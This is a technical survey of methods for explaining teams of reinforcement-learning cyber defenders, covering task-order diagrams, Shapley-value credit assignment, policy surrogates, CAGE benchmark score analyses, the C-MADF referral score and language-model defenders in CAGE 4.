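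Synchronised timestamps show which of the two events came first if the gap between them is larger than the possible difference between the clocks. Suppose each clock is within one second of the true time, so the two can differ by at most two seconds. If A finished restoring the PC at 02:14:05 and B reopened the traffic at 02:14:09, the PC was clean before the traffic reopened. If the entries were only one second apart, either order would be possible. The timestamp must also mark the end of the restoration, not its start.

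CAGE 4 uses one step count for all agents, so an engineer could add the missing order. The Hasse diagram is more useful for drones that lose contact or machines whose clocks have drifted apart. Even an exact timeline would not prove that B waited for A, because B might reopen traffic whenever its own server is clean, and A might have happened to finish first. To find out, the engineer could delay A's restoration in a simulator and see whether B still waits.

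She also has to make sure that the log lists what happened. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that if an agent is still busy with one action, the simulator discards any new action ordered for it and reports no error. The team loses one point for a discarded restoration, as it does for a real one. Software that infers completed tasks from rewards could therefore record a restoration that never took place. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that stops the H-MARL Expert defenders from giving such orders, the score fell by 145.98 points, although the actions carried out were the same at every step. A summary of teamwork in CAGE 4 should use only the actions that the simulator carried out.

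### Answering "when", "why not" and "what"

An analyst may prefer to ask a question, such as "When does B reopen the traffic?" To answer it, Boggess and colleagues' software collects diagrams from many simulated runs and finds the point in each where B reopens the traffic. If a path connects a task to that point, in either direction, it shows which comes first. The software stores tasks with no such path in an "uncertainty dictionary".

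An engineer chooses which features might matter, such as "server checked" and "PC restored". The software records whether each feature is true at every point in the diagrams, and counts uncertain features as true so as not to miss a possible condition. It then uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard way of shortening logical formulas, to find what distinguishes the points where B reopens the traffic from the rest. The algorithm merges cases that differ in only one feature. For example, if B reopens traffic after a clean check both by day and by night, the formula omits the time of day. Finally, a template turns the formula into a sentence, using "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

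For "why not" questions, the user describes a situation in which the task did not happen, and the software looks for conditions that were present when the task did happen. For "what" questions, it lists tasks that directly follow a given task as certain, and tasks with no known order as possible. In the malware incident, the answers would be roughly as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When does B reopen the traffic? | B must have checked its server. The PC may need to be restored |
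| Why did B not reopen the traffic as soon as the PC was restored? | B must check its server |
| Why did B not reopen the traffic as soon as its server was clean? | The PC may need to be restored |
| What happens after the warning? | A restores the PC and B blocks traffic |
| What happens after B checks its server? | B reopens the traffic. A may also restore the PC |

Here, "may" means only that the logs do not show the order of the two tasks. A could have finished cleaning the PC before B reopened the traffic in every run. "Must" covers only the runs in the sample. If a warning came before every block in those runs, the software would list the warning as a requirement, even if B ignored it.

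In the search-and-rescue simulation, an answer to a "when" question contained 9 certain and 2 uncertain features, compared with 54 when the researchers merged separate explanations for each robot. But answers become unwieldy when tasks are mostly unordered. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer contained 153 uncertain features and no certain ones. Defenders that rarely communicate could produce similar results. The worst-case running time also roughly triples with each added feature, although every answer in the experiments took less than a second.

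### Finding patterns of joint action

*MEASE* (Multi-agent Episodic Action Sequence Explanation; Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) summarises many runs as a timetable of joint actions. It begins with an episodic memory, a neural network that stores patterns in a form an engineer can read directly. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of each task.

The memory's first task is to recognise events, which record which agents did what and when. It compares each new event, x, with a stored one, w, using

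match = |x ∧ w| / |x|,

where ∧ takes the smaller of each pair of entries and |·| adds the entries up. If the match reaches a threshold, the memory treats the event as an example of the stored pattern, and otherwise it creates a new pattern. It then stores each run as a sequence of events, with the activation of older events fading so that their strength records their order. The threshold for merging sequences is much looser than the one for events. In a task where three agents balance a ball on a platform, the memory reduced almost 100,000 events to 3,883 event patterns and 59 patterns of whole runs.

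The software turns a stored run into an explanation by dividing it into ten intervals and averaging the events in each. It drops any action that fewer than two agents took and merges identical neighbouring intervals. This usually shortens the run by 90 to 95 per cent.

In one test task, a battle in the computer game StarCraft II, four tanks have to defeat enemy units and reach a target. According to the explanation, the tanks retreat west, spread out to the north and south, retreat again and then advance. From step 13, they concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time.

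Wai and colleagues tested this explanation by having the tanks follow it instead of their trained policies. In ten sets of 1,000 games, the tanks won 93.2 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent under the trained policies. The researchers then altered the timetable.

| Timetable | Games won |
|---|---|
| As extracted | 93.2% |
| Tanks spread west and north at step 4, not south and north | 88.1% |
| Tanks move north and west at step 8, not just west | 69.9% |
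| Tanks do not spread out | 19.8% |

The test is demanding, because tanks following a plausible summary that left out the spreading would have lost most of their games. It shows that the timetable contains enough of the team's behaviour to win, but not why the trained tanks behave that way. The trained tanks may open fire at step 13 because an enemy has come into range, but tanks following the timetable fire at that step regardless. This task has little randomness, so the two rules lead to the same result. If the enemy arrived ten steps later, the tanks following the timetable would fire too early. Wai and colleagues plan to add information about the agents' surroundings to the explanations.

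In the malware incident, replaying B's steps at the recorded times would also not show whether B had responded to the warning or to the traffic.

MEASE also suits teams of interchangeable agents better than teams with roles. It records how many agents took an action but not which ones. In the malware incident, A or B carried out each important step alone, so the software would drop all of those steps and might report only that the team monitored the network. Lowering the threshold to one agent would keep the steps but still not show which agent took each one.

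*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) tries to explain more of the reasons behind a strategy. In the strategy game MicroRTS, where one player controls many units, the software estimates how changing one quantity, such as the number of workers, affects another when the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow from the first to the second on a graph if the 95 per cent interval for the effect excludes zero. The method assumes that the engineer has included every relevant quantity. If she listed warnings and blocks but left out traffic volume, the graph might show that warnings cause blocks, even though B responds only to the traffic.

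### What the user studies found

Before working on agents without a common clock, the Virginia and Bar-Ilan researchers studied teams under central control. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) assumed that one joint policy has access to the state of every agent. Their software finds the most probable path from start to finish and charts it, with a row for each agent and a column for each moment when a task is completed. The order of tasks is always known, so answers to users' questions don't need the word "may". The answers also leave out irrelevant agents and features. For example, the answer to a question about when a drone rescues a victim mentions the ground robot that has to help, but not a fire elsewhere.

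In that study, 116 people answered questions about search-and-rescue robots. The later work on Hasse diagrams had two smaller studies, also about search and rescue. Every participant tried both the new method and a simpler alternative.

| Explanation | Participants | Alternative | Correct answers, new method and alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart (2022) | 116 | Animation of the most probable run | 1.8 and 0.9 out of 2 |
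| Answers to questions (2022) | 116 | Answers without the relevance filter | 5.2 and 2.3 out of 6 |
| Summary from Hasse diagrams (2026) | 20 | Separate graph for each agent | 4.25 and 3.1 out of 6 |
| Answers to questions (2026) | 21 | Separate answers merged together | Significantly more with the new method for all three types of question |

The differences are large, but the 2022 statistics overstate their precision because the degrees of freedom in the reported tests match the number of answers, as if each had come from a different person.

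In the 2026 study of summaries, participants saw a table of who did what and a list of rules about the order of tasks instead of a Hasse diagram, so the result does not show whether people can read the diagrams. They rated these summaries higher on only one of seven measures, completeness, even though they already knew how many questions they had answered correctly. The 2022 charts had a similar result. Answers to questions were rated higher on all seven measures in both years.

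The large advantage for answers with "may" is partly due to the questions. One offered "maybe" as a reply, and another asked participants to select every task that could happen next. The alternative explanations contained no information about uncertainty, so participants had little chance of answering these questions well from them. The study still shows that people can use information about uncertainty, and it did not slow participants down.

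Wai and colleagues asked 31 people to watch ten recordings of the StarCraft II tasks, first without explanations and then with them. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the team better, or compare MEASE with another kind of explanation. The ratings are therefore weak evidence, especially since the summaries from Hasse diagrams improved people's answers but hardly changed their ratings.

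Understanding an explanation may not help people work with the agents either. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 38 participants worked with an agent that explained itself by text, by speech or not at all. The explanations did not improve immediate performance, but the sample was too small to detect medium-sized effects, and most participants were experienced gamers who may not have needed simple status messages. None of these studies set out to recruit security analysts.

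### Dividing the credit for a result

When agents are trained with a shared reward, it is unclear how much each one contributed. Researchers often measure this with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join one by one.

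Suppose that in incidents like the malware case, A alone saves 20 hours of service, B alone saves 30, and both together save 100. With neither agent, the team saves nothing.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 80 |
| B, then A | 70 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 45 | 55 |

For a team N of n agents, with v(S) as the result that a group S achieves, the value for agent i is

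φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i. The values add up to the team's result. Agents that always contribute equally receive equal credit, and an agent that never changes the result receives none. A negative value, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains, identifies an agent that makes the team's performance worse.

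*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) applied the method to trained agents in two games. In one game, six agents harvested apples, and one agent had a value close to zero. When the researchers removed that agent, the team's reward stayed at about 450. An engineer could use the same test to find a defender that contributes nothing.

The amount of computation grows quickly, because n agents can form 2ⁿ groups and each group needs many runs. Five defenders form 32 groups, but 20 form more than a million. Heuillet and colleagues therefore sampled groups at random. In a game with three predators of equal speed, their estimates differed from the exact values by 5 per cent on average. Sampling is still slow. With five harvesting agents, 1,000 samples per agent took about ten hours on a desktop processor. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in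 Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that needs less computation, based on how much the team loses without each agent. In the example, A would score 70 and B 80. These add up to more than the 100 hours saved, because both scores include the benefit of working together.

The results depend on how an agent's absence is simulated. Heuillet and colleagues had the agent do nothing, act at random or copy another agent's actions. In the harvesting game, doing nothing and acting at random gave values that differed by 73.1 reward units on average. They prefer to have the agent do nothing, because random actions can themselves cause damage. For a network, the best comparison may be whatever would replace the agent, such as a firewall with fixed rules.

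The remaining agents may also behave oddly without a partner they trained with. If A has learned to wait for B's block before restoring a PC, it might wait forever when B is missing and save nothing. A's value would then fall from 45 to 35 and B's would rise to 65, although neither had acted differently in the actual incidents.

A Shapley value also does not show how the agents cooperated. In the example, 50 of the 100 hours exist only because A and B worked together, and the calculation splits these equally without showing that a warning connected the two. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) adds a separate index for such joint effects. Shapley values also average over every order in which agents could join, which poorly suits a plan with a fixed sequence. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on teams of language-model agents, therefore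 argues that structured cooperation needs measures of value that take the structure into account.

Heuillet and colleagues stress that their values are averages over many runs and cannot explain a single run or action. *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2024) partly overcomes this limit by starting every simulated run from one chosen state. For each sample, the method runs the simulation with and without the agent, using the same random seed so that chance affects both runs in the same way. An analyst could then ask how much A and B each contributed from the moment A found the malware. But she would need a simulator that reproduces the network at that moment, including any intruder activity the defenders had not detected.

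The score being divided must also be meaningful. Rice and colleagues found that penalties for restoring machines account for 41.4 per cent of the points lost by KEEP, a leading CAGE 4 defender, so an agent's share of that score would partly reflect how often it restores machines. The scores are also noisy. The average scores of two identical versions of KEEP differed by as much as 14.9 points over the same 100 network scenarios, so a contribution smaller than that could be due to chance.

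### Which methods researchers have tried on cyber defence

None of the studies of Hasse diagrams, MEASE, causal graphs or Shapley values described here tested its method on a team of cyber defenders.

| Method | Tasks in the studies | Tested on cyber defence |
|---|---|---|
| Charts for centrally controlled teams | Search and rescue, warehouse, foraging | No |
| Hasse diagrams and answers with "may" | Search and rescue, warehouse, foraging, opening doors for other agents | No |
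| MEASE | Balancing a ball, moving through a narrow passage, StarCraft II | No |
| Causal graphs | MicroRTS and other standard test environments | No |
| Shapley values | Catching prey, harvesting apples, adjusting mobile-phone antennas | No |
| Inferring roles by clustering trajectories | Games, warehouse, simulated networks and drones | Yes |

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system in which one policy pursues threats and a more cautious one challenges it. Zhang et al. tested it on CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. A human sees how strongly the two policies disagree and can step in when the evidence is unclear, but the system does not explain how defenders in different parts of a network divided the work.

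CAGE 4 would be a practical place to try the other methods. Its common step count would remove most of the "may" answers, and its five defenders form few enough groups to calculate Shapley values without sampling. Engineers would first have to define a completed task, which is harder for a defender than for a robot delivering a parcel, because a defender can finish checking a server and still have missed the malware on it.

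## Explaining a single decision of a trained defender

A diagram of the team's tasks can show an analyst that agent B blocked the office's traffic after agent A's warning, but not whether the warning caused the block. B's policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. To explain the block, an engineer can calculate how much each input raised the probability of blocking, copy the policy into a simpler model that people can read, or compare the block with the actions B did not take.

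### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a decision. The Shapley value, which can divide a team's result among its agents, also works for this. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the amount to divide is the difference in an action's probability between knowing every input and knowing none:

π(a | all inputs) − π(a | no inputs) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

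Here φᵢ, the share of input i, is the change in probability when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. The network cannot run with an input missing, so the engineer has to supply values for the unknown inputs. One way is to average the network's output over all recorded situations that match the known inputs.

Suppose B has only two inputs, A's warning and a surge in office traffic. Its policy is to block whenever there is a surge and never otherwise, so the warning has no effect on its decisions. Surges occur in 20 per cent of all recorded situations but in 80 per cent of those with a warning, because malware usually causes both. Tonight there is a warning and a surge.

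| Known inputs | Average chance that B blocks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Warning | 0.8 |
| Surge | 1.0 |
| Warning and surge | 1.0 |

If the warning becomes known first, it adds 0.6 and the surge adds 0.2. If the surge becomes known first, it adds 0.8 and the warning adds nothing. On average, the warning is credited with 0.3 and the surge with 0.5, which add up to the total rise of 0.8. The warning gets more than a third of the credit, even though B would have blocked without it.

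The calculation is correct, but it credits an input for helping to predict B's action, even if B doesn't respond to that input. The engineer could instead fill in a missing input at random, without regard to the other input's value. The surge would then receive the full 0.8 and the warning nothing. But the network would be given combinations of inputs that rarely or never occurred in training, and its response to those may mean little. An analyst needs to know how the software treated missing inputs before she interprets the shares.

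She also needs to know which quantity the software divided among the inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes. For B, these are the chance that it blocks, the reward it goes on to earn, and an estimate of that reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) found that applying the method to a value function explains only the estimate. A chart of "important inputs" made this way might show why the estimated reward was low, but not why B blocked the traffic.

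### Copying the policy into a simpler model

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the observation and ends in an action. If a tree that copied B's policy tested traffic volume but never warnings, the analyst could see that at a glance. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) trains such a tree with DAgger, an imitation learning method. The tree first learns from situations that the original policy encountered. Its mistakes then lead it into unfamiliar situations. The software adds these to the training data, along with the action the original policy would have taken in each, and trains the tree again.

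Large decision trees are hard to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches one step at a time and measures the reward after each cut, so an engineer can see how much reward is lost as the tree gets simpler. But a pruned tree could earn the same reward as the trained defender by choosing different actions, in which case it would not explain the defender's decisions. The engineer should also measure how often the tree and the defender choose the same action, and check that they do so for the decision being explained.

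Another approach is to copy the policy's behaviour only near one observation. LIME, a widely used method, does this by fitting a linear formula to the policy's outputs near that observation. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, point out that small changes in the data can produce very different formulas, so an analyst might receive two conflicting reasons for the same blocking decision.

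Their alternative shows what the agent is likely to do next. The software makes many copies of the current situation, runs the policy forward from each in a simulator, and groups the copies by the action the policy chooses. It repeats this at every step to build a tree. Each point in the tree gives an action, the chance of reaching it, the estimated reward and examples of situations that lead there. For B, the tree might show a block, then a check of the server, then an 85 per cent chance of reopening the traffic and a 15 per cent chance of restoring the server.

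Mern and colleagues intended the method for systems that recommend responses to a human analyst, who could then approve a whole course of action instead of one step. They tried it on a cyber-security task and on planning vaccine deliveries. The tree predicts B's behaviour but gives only examples of what leads to each action, and its predictions depend on the simulator. If the state of the network is uncertain, the software starts from a range of possible states, and somebody has to judge how likely each one is.

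### Comparing the actions an agent did not take

Some agents learn an action value, Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose B's values are −3.0 for blocking the traffic, −3.2 for checking the server first and −9.0 for monitoring. If an analyst asks why B didn't keep monitoring, the clear answer is that monitoring had three times the estimated loss of blocking. Blocking and checking had similar values, so she could reasonably have preferred to check the server first.

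Many defenders learn a probability for each action but not a value. An engineer can estimate the values by starting a simulator at the moment of the decision, trying each action in turn and averaging the results over many runs. These estimates are in reward points, so the analyst also needs to know what a point represents.

In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) use action values to explain how simulated attackers learn. They trained the attackers in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of company networks, and analysed them on two levels. The strategic level covers how much an attacker explores and how it behaves before and after it compromises half the network. The tactical level covers how its action values change during training and which past experiences the algorithm uses most to update them.

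On chain-shaped networks of 22 and 100 machines, the attackers learned to value cracking a local password store most. On a network of 500 machines, they preferred probing other machines to find out whether they ran Windows. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a strategy of scouting large networks first. The analysis also showed that prioritised experience replay, which repeats the most surprising experiences more often, made learning less stable on the two largest networks. Persistently large errors in the value estimates helped to explain why.

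Some of the strategic evidence is weaker. Goel and colleagues interpret the rise in average cumulative reward on the largest network, from 385 early in an attack to 611 late in it, as a shift from exploration to exploitation. But attackers earn rewards by compromising machines, so the total would tend to rise as they compromised more, even if their tactics stayed the same.

The action values are also averages over all the states an attacker visited. They show which actions it came to favour, but to explain a single choice, an engineer would need the values in the state where the attacker made it. The study ran entirely in simulation and did not test whether practitioners found the explanations useful.

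### What two studies found about CAGE defenders

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied several of these ideas to CAGE 2. Their defenders received 52 bits, four for each of 13 hosts, which encoded the challenge's usual information on scans, exploits and the attacker's access.

The simulator has two active attackers. B-line starts with the network layout and heads straight for the operational server, while Meander has to search for the server. Foley and colleagues trained specialist defenders against each, with a controller to choose between them. In this case, explaining the attackers' behaviour directly improved the defence. The researchers charted the attackers' opening moves and noticed that only Meander scanned two different hosts within the first four steps. A simple rule using this difference identified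 both attackers correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. An earlier learned controller, also judged after four steps, identified B-line 76.8 per cent of the time and never identified Meander.

They then removed one kind of information at a time from the defenders' observations. The average reward of the specialist against Meander fell from about −18 to −45 without information about scans, and to −781 without information about the attacker's access. SHAP, a common tool for calculating Shapley values, also ranked access first for every specialist, followed by scans and, where the specialist received it, whether its last action had succeeded.

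The two methods did not always agree. One specialist against B-line lost the most reward without information about scans, although SHAP ranked access higher. The results may still be consistent, because removing information measures its effect on the outcome, while SHAP here measures its effect on the policy's output. An input might rarely change the agent's choice but greatly affect the outcome when it does.

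Foley and colleagues conclude that the defenders "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts". The evidence supports the narrower claim that the defenders' actions depend heavily on information about the attacker's access. An agent could depend on this information and still respond to it badly.

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) checked how useful defenders' actions were. They studied Cardiffuni and Mindrake, which came first and third in the CAGE 2 challenge. Before every defensive action, they recorded the true state of each host, which the defenders could not see.

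| Behaviour | Finding |
|---|---|
| Removing an intruder with ordinary user access | About 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were removals, but only 0.26% of its actions were removals from a host where an intruder had such access |
| Restoring a host | In 65–70% of cases the intruder had only user access, so a removal would have worked without the penalty |
| Placing decoys | Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access at once |
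| Clearing intrusions | Both defenders usually cleared a host within one or two steps |

Only about one in 215 of Cardiffuni's removals could have removed an attacker. Cardiffuni still won, because CAGE 2 does not penalise useless removals. Claypoole and colleagues found that when there was no successful attack to respond to, the defenders usually took their most common action, which was removal for Cardiffuni and placing decoys for Mindrake.

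Attribution software would still divide the credit for each useless removal among the inputs. An analyst might then conclude that Cardiffuni had detected an intruder, when a better explanation is that removal carried no penalty and nothing more urgent was happening. To test this, an engineer could replace the removal with "do nothing" in a simulator and see whether the result changes. A single removal with no effect may still have been a sensible precaution, so she should also check how often similar removals succeed.

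### What a benchmark score hides

In CAGE 4, an order to restore a machine takes a point off the team's score even if the agent is too busy to carry it out. Rice and colleagues show that this penalty can greatly change a defender's score without changing what it does on the network. They gave KEEP, a leading defender, a rule that used the network's true state to order a restoration of any compromised host. One version sent its orders immediately, while the other waited until the agent was free. Both carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes, but the version that sent orders immediately scored about −520 and the one that waited scored about −193.

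The same penalty for restorations accounts for much of the gap between published defenders. In Rice and colleagues' tests, H-MARL Expert scored 50.89 points better than KEEP, and 40.3 of those points came from ordering fewer restorations, about 37 per episode compared with 77. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much better H-MARL Expert kept intruders out.

Scores also don't show how much a defender's behaviour depends on chance. KEEP gives each action a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. These random choices, and the events that follow from them, account for 88.9 per cent of the variation in its score from episode to episode, far more than differences between network scenarios. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its average score fell from −187 to −552. An explanation that covers only the most probable action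 would describe a much worse defender, and perhaps an action that KEEP didn't take. The analyst should also see the probabilities, for example that B had a 60 per cent chance of blocking and a 30 per cent chance of checking the server.

A decision can also follow from the evidence and still be wrong about the network. Rice and colleagues report that 71.6 per cent of KEEP's restorations were on hosts that had triggered an alert since their last clean-up, though this figure may be somewhat high. Only 45.6 per cent were on hosts that an intruder held. "It restored the host because of an alert" would therefore often be a fair description of the evidence, but it would not confirm an intrusion.

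CAGE 4's standard record makes such checks difficult because it omits the true state and the reward at each step, and shows a discarded order as "Sleep". An analyst might therefore try to explain why B chose to wait when it had ordered a restoration. She needs a log of what B observed, the probability of each action, what B ordered and what the simulator carried out.

She also needs to know about any software around the policy. KEEP's wrapper checks whether an agent is busy and, if so, doesn't query the neural network for an action. Attribution applied to the network can't explain such a step, because the network wasn't used.

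### C-MADF and its score for referring decisions to a person

The methods above explain a decision after the agent has made it. C-MADF (Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework), by Zhang and colleagues, pairs an action-seeking policy with a cautious one and uses explanation scores to decide when a person should take over.

1. **Learning a causal model.** The software starts with historical telemetry, such as logs and traffic data, and connects every pair of variables. It removes a connection if the two variables are statistically independent once it accounts for a few others. For example, alerts and outgoing traffic may both rise during backups but be unrelated otherwise. Further rules give the remaining connections a direction.
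2. **Setting the order of investigation.** People define stages such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution. The software permits a step from one stage to another if it makes sense in this scheme and the causal model supports it. The system cannot go straight from an alert to "threat mitigated", for instance.
3. **Comparing two policies.** Both policies choose among the permitted actions, from a total of 18. They have the same inputs and network design but different rewards. The action-seeking policy earns most by stopping threats, and the cautious one by opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. The software measures how far they disagree.
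4. **Scoring the decision.** The software calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS). It refers the decision to a person if the score is too low or the two policies disagree too much.

The permitted steps work like a role's action mask, so they can faithfully explain why the system did not take a forbidden one. The score concerns the choice among the actions that remain:

ETS = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

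The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1, and each part of the score also runs from 0 to 1.

| Part | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Clarity | A few inputs receive most of the credit; a simple linear formula fits the action values nearby; small changes in the inputs leave the ranking of actions the same |
| Completeness | The system met many similar situations in training; it takes varied actions in similar situations; varied inputs receive credit |
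| Confidence | The best action has a clear lead; repeated estimates of its value agree; the two policies agree |

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a decision scores 0.82, which is above a threshold they don't state, so the system proceeds without having to consult a person. If the three parts of the score are weighted equally, each could have scored 0.82, or clarity and completeness could each have scored 0.98 and confidence only 0.50. An analyst would probably want to review a decision with the second set of scores, but could not distinguish it from the first by the total.

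Some parts of the score also conflict. Clarity rises when a few inputs receive most of the credit and the ranking of actions is stable, while completeness rises when the credit is more varied and the policy takes varied actions in similar situations. An erratic policy could therefore regain in completeness some of what it loses in clarity.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights by matching the score to a measure of reliability based on whether the recommended action was correct, stable and consistent with the causal model. They acknowledge that the score measures the system's reliability, not human trust. A high ETS doesn't mean that an analyst has understood the decision or even seen an explanation.

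According to the paper's text, strong disagreement suspends the action until a person decides, but the step-by-step procedure executes or simulates the action before it calculates the score. If an engineer followed that procedure on a real network, B could cut off the office before anyone could object.

### What C-MADF's results leave untested

Zhang and colleagues used the recorded traffic in CICIoT2023 to compare C-MADF with three existing detection systems and with versions of C-MADF that each lacked one component. Precision is the share of alarms that were real attacks, recall is the share of attacks detected, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that caused an alarm.

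| System | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUGAT-LSTM | 0.979 | 0.905 | 11.2% |
| BiLSTM | 0.982 | 0.915 | 9.7% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 0.985 | 0.941 | 8.4% |
| C-MADF | 0.997 | 0.961 | 1.8% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 0.903 | 0.959 | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the cautious policy | 0.963 | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the action-seeking policy | 0.957 | 0.972 | 25.1% |

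C-MADF did better than the three existing systems on every measure, and removing any component caused many more false alarms. Puzzlingly, the system raised more alarms and missed fewer attacks with only the cautious policy left, when it should have done the opposite. Zhang and colleagues say this version shows that the action-seeking policy helps to detect attacks, yet recall was higher without it.

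The precision would also be much lower on most real networks. The reported figures imply that about 85 per cent of the test records were attacks. If only one record in 1,000 were an attack and the other rates stayed the same, about 5 per cent of C-MADF's alarms would be real:

0.961 × 0.001 / (0.961 × 0.001 + 0.018 × 0.999) ≈ 0.05

Recorded traffic doesn't change in response to a defender's actions. On a live network, an attacker might switch to another machine after a block, and users might lose a service they needed. The reported measures show whether C-MADF told attacks from harmless traffic, but not whether it investigated in a sensible order or contained an intruder without too much disruption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show the system is ready for use.

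The evidence for the ETS is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that high scores went with strong causal support and agreement between the policies, but they give no figures. Agreement is also part of the score, so its link with high scores is partly true by definition. The two policies could also agree and both be wrong, for example if an attacker had tampered with data they both relied on. Zhang and colleagues suggest using different kinds of models for the two policies to reduce this risk.

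No analysts took part in the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how quickly analysts decide, how often they overrule the system and how demanding they find the work. An analyst who receives too many referrals may stop reading them carefully. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping related cases and limiting how many each analyst receives in a given period, while letting urgent cases through immediately.

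### Connecting inputs to roles and missions

Even a perfect attribution would not show which mission an action served, because it covers only the inputs to the agent's policy. B's block can serve containment, recovery or both, depending on the team's plan and the state of the incident, so two blocks with the same attribution could serve different missions.

An organisational specification can supply the missing purpose. A program can tell from the log which of B's goals were due at the time and which of those the block served. Replaying the incident without A's warning then shows whether B would have blocked anyway. Together, these results determine what the analyst can truthfully say about the block.

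| Did the block serve a goal that was due? | Would B have blocked without the warning? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | B blocked in response to the warning, and the block served containment |
| Yes | Yes | The block served containment, but B did not need the warning to make it |
| No | No | B responded to the warning, but its role did not call for a block at that point |
| No | Yes | Neither the plan nor the warning explains the block, so the engineer should examine other inputs |

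If B chooses its actions at random, the engineer should compare the probability of a block with and without the warning, because a single replay could differ by chance.

The engineer could also test whether B is pursuing a goal or only responding to the warning. The warning would stay the same, but another firewall would already be blocking the office's traffic. If B can observe that block and still adds its own, it is probably reacting to the warning whether or not more containment is needed. If B moves on to checking the server, the case for a goal-based explanation is stronger.

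A designer could also make the mission one of the policy's inputs. C-MADF does something similar, giving its policies the current stage of the investigation along with the telemetry. An engineer could calculate how much the stage contributed to a decision, or change it from "containment" to "evidence gathering" and see whether the decision changes. For B, the input could name the active mission. If changing it from "contain" to "recover" never changed B's choice, the mission would be only a label in the log. None of the studies described here tried this with a team of defenders. The designer would have to train the agents on enough different missions for them to learn to use the input.

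## Language-model defenders and the reasons they state

A language model can take its mission in plain English. If a designer writes "You are the gatekeeper. Contain intruders and keep the login server running", the model can make some sense of this without practice on the network, because it has learned from a huge amount of text. It can also write a reason for each action, whereas a trained policy outputs only the action. But this reason is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the action.

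### How a language model defends a network

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. Ordinary software collects the latest alerts, puts them in a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns text that includes a tool call, which names a command and its target. For example, a call might block traffic from the office to the servers. The software checks that the command is valid, runs it and adds the result to the next prompt. The agent can send messages to other agents in the same way.

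*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* describes language-model agents in CAGE 4. The fixed part of the prompt gives the model the role of a cybersecurity expert defending a network, defines the possible actions and shows examples of good replies. The other part is new at every step and contains the agent's name, the phase of the operational mission, the agent's last action and whether it worked, any suspicious activity, and messages from the other defenders. The model must reply with an action and a reason. If the software cannot read the reply, the agent does nothing for that step.

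When the researchers left out the definition of "Remove", which deletes malicious processes, the model assumed that the action disconnected a host.

CAGE 4 lets each defender send the others eight bits per step, and the researchers gave each bit a fixed meaning.

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | One bit for each defender's part of the network, set to 1 if the sender has detected malicious activity coming from there |
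| 5 and 6 | The sender's own part of the network: 00 for no compromise, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, 10 for an intruder with user access, 11 for one with administrator access |
| 7 | 1 if the sender is still busy with an action |

Suppose agent A in the malware incident finds an intruder with user access on a PC and is free to act. It sends 00000100. Agent B learns that A's part of the network has an intruder, but not which PC is infected or how B should respond. An analyst can read this message as easily as B can, unlike the signals that agents develop during training.

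### Scores against trained defenders

The researchers compared a team of five defenders running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a team running KEEP, the trained defender. Against several kinds of attacker, the KEEP team's average score was −493 and the language-model team's was −2,547. The language-model team took 4,705 seconds, about 104 times as long as the KEEP team's 45 seconds. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language-model team's score was worse than the score with no defenders.

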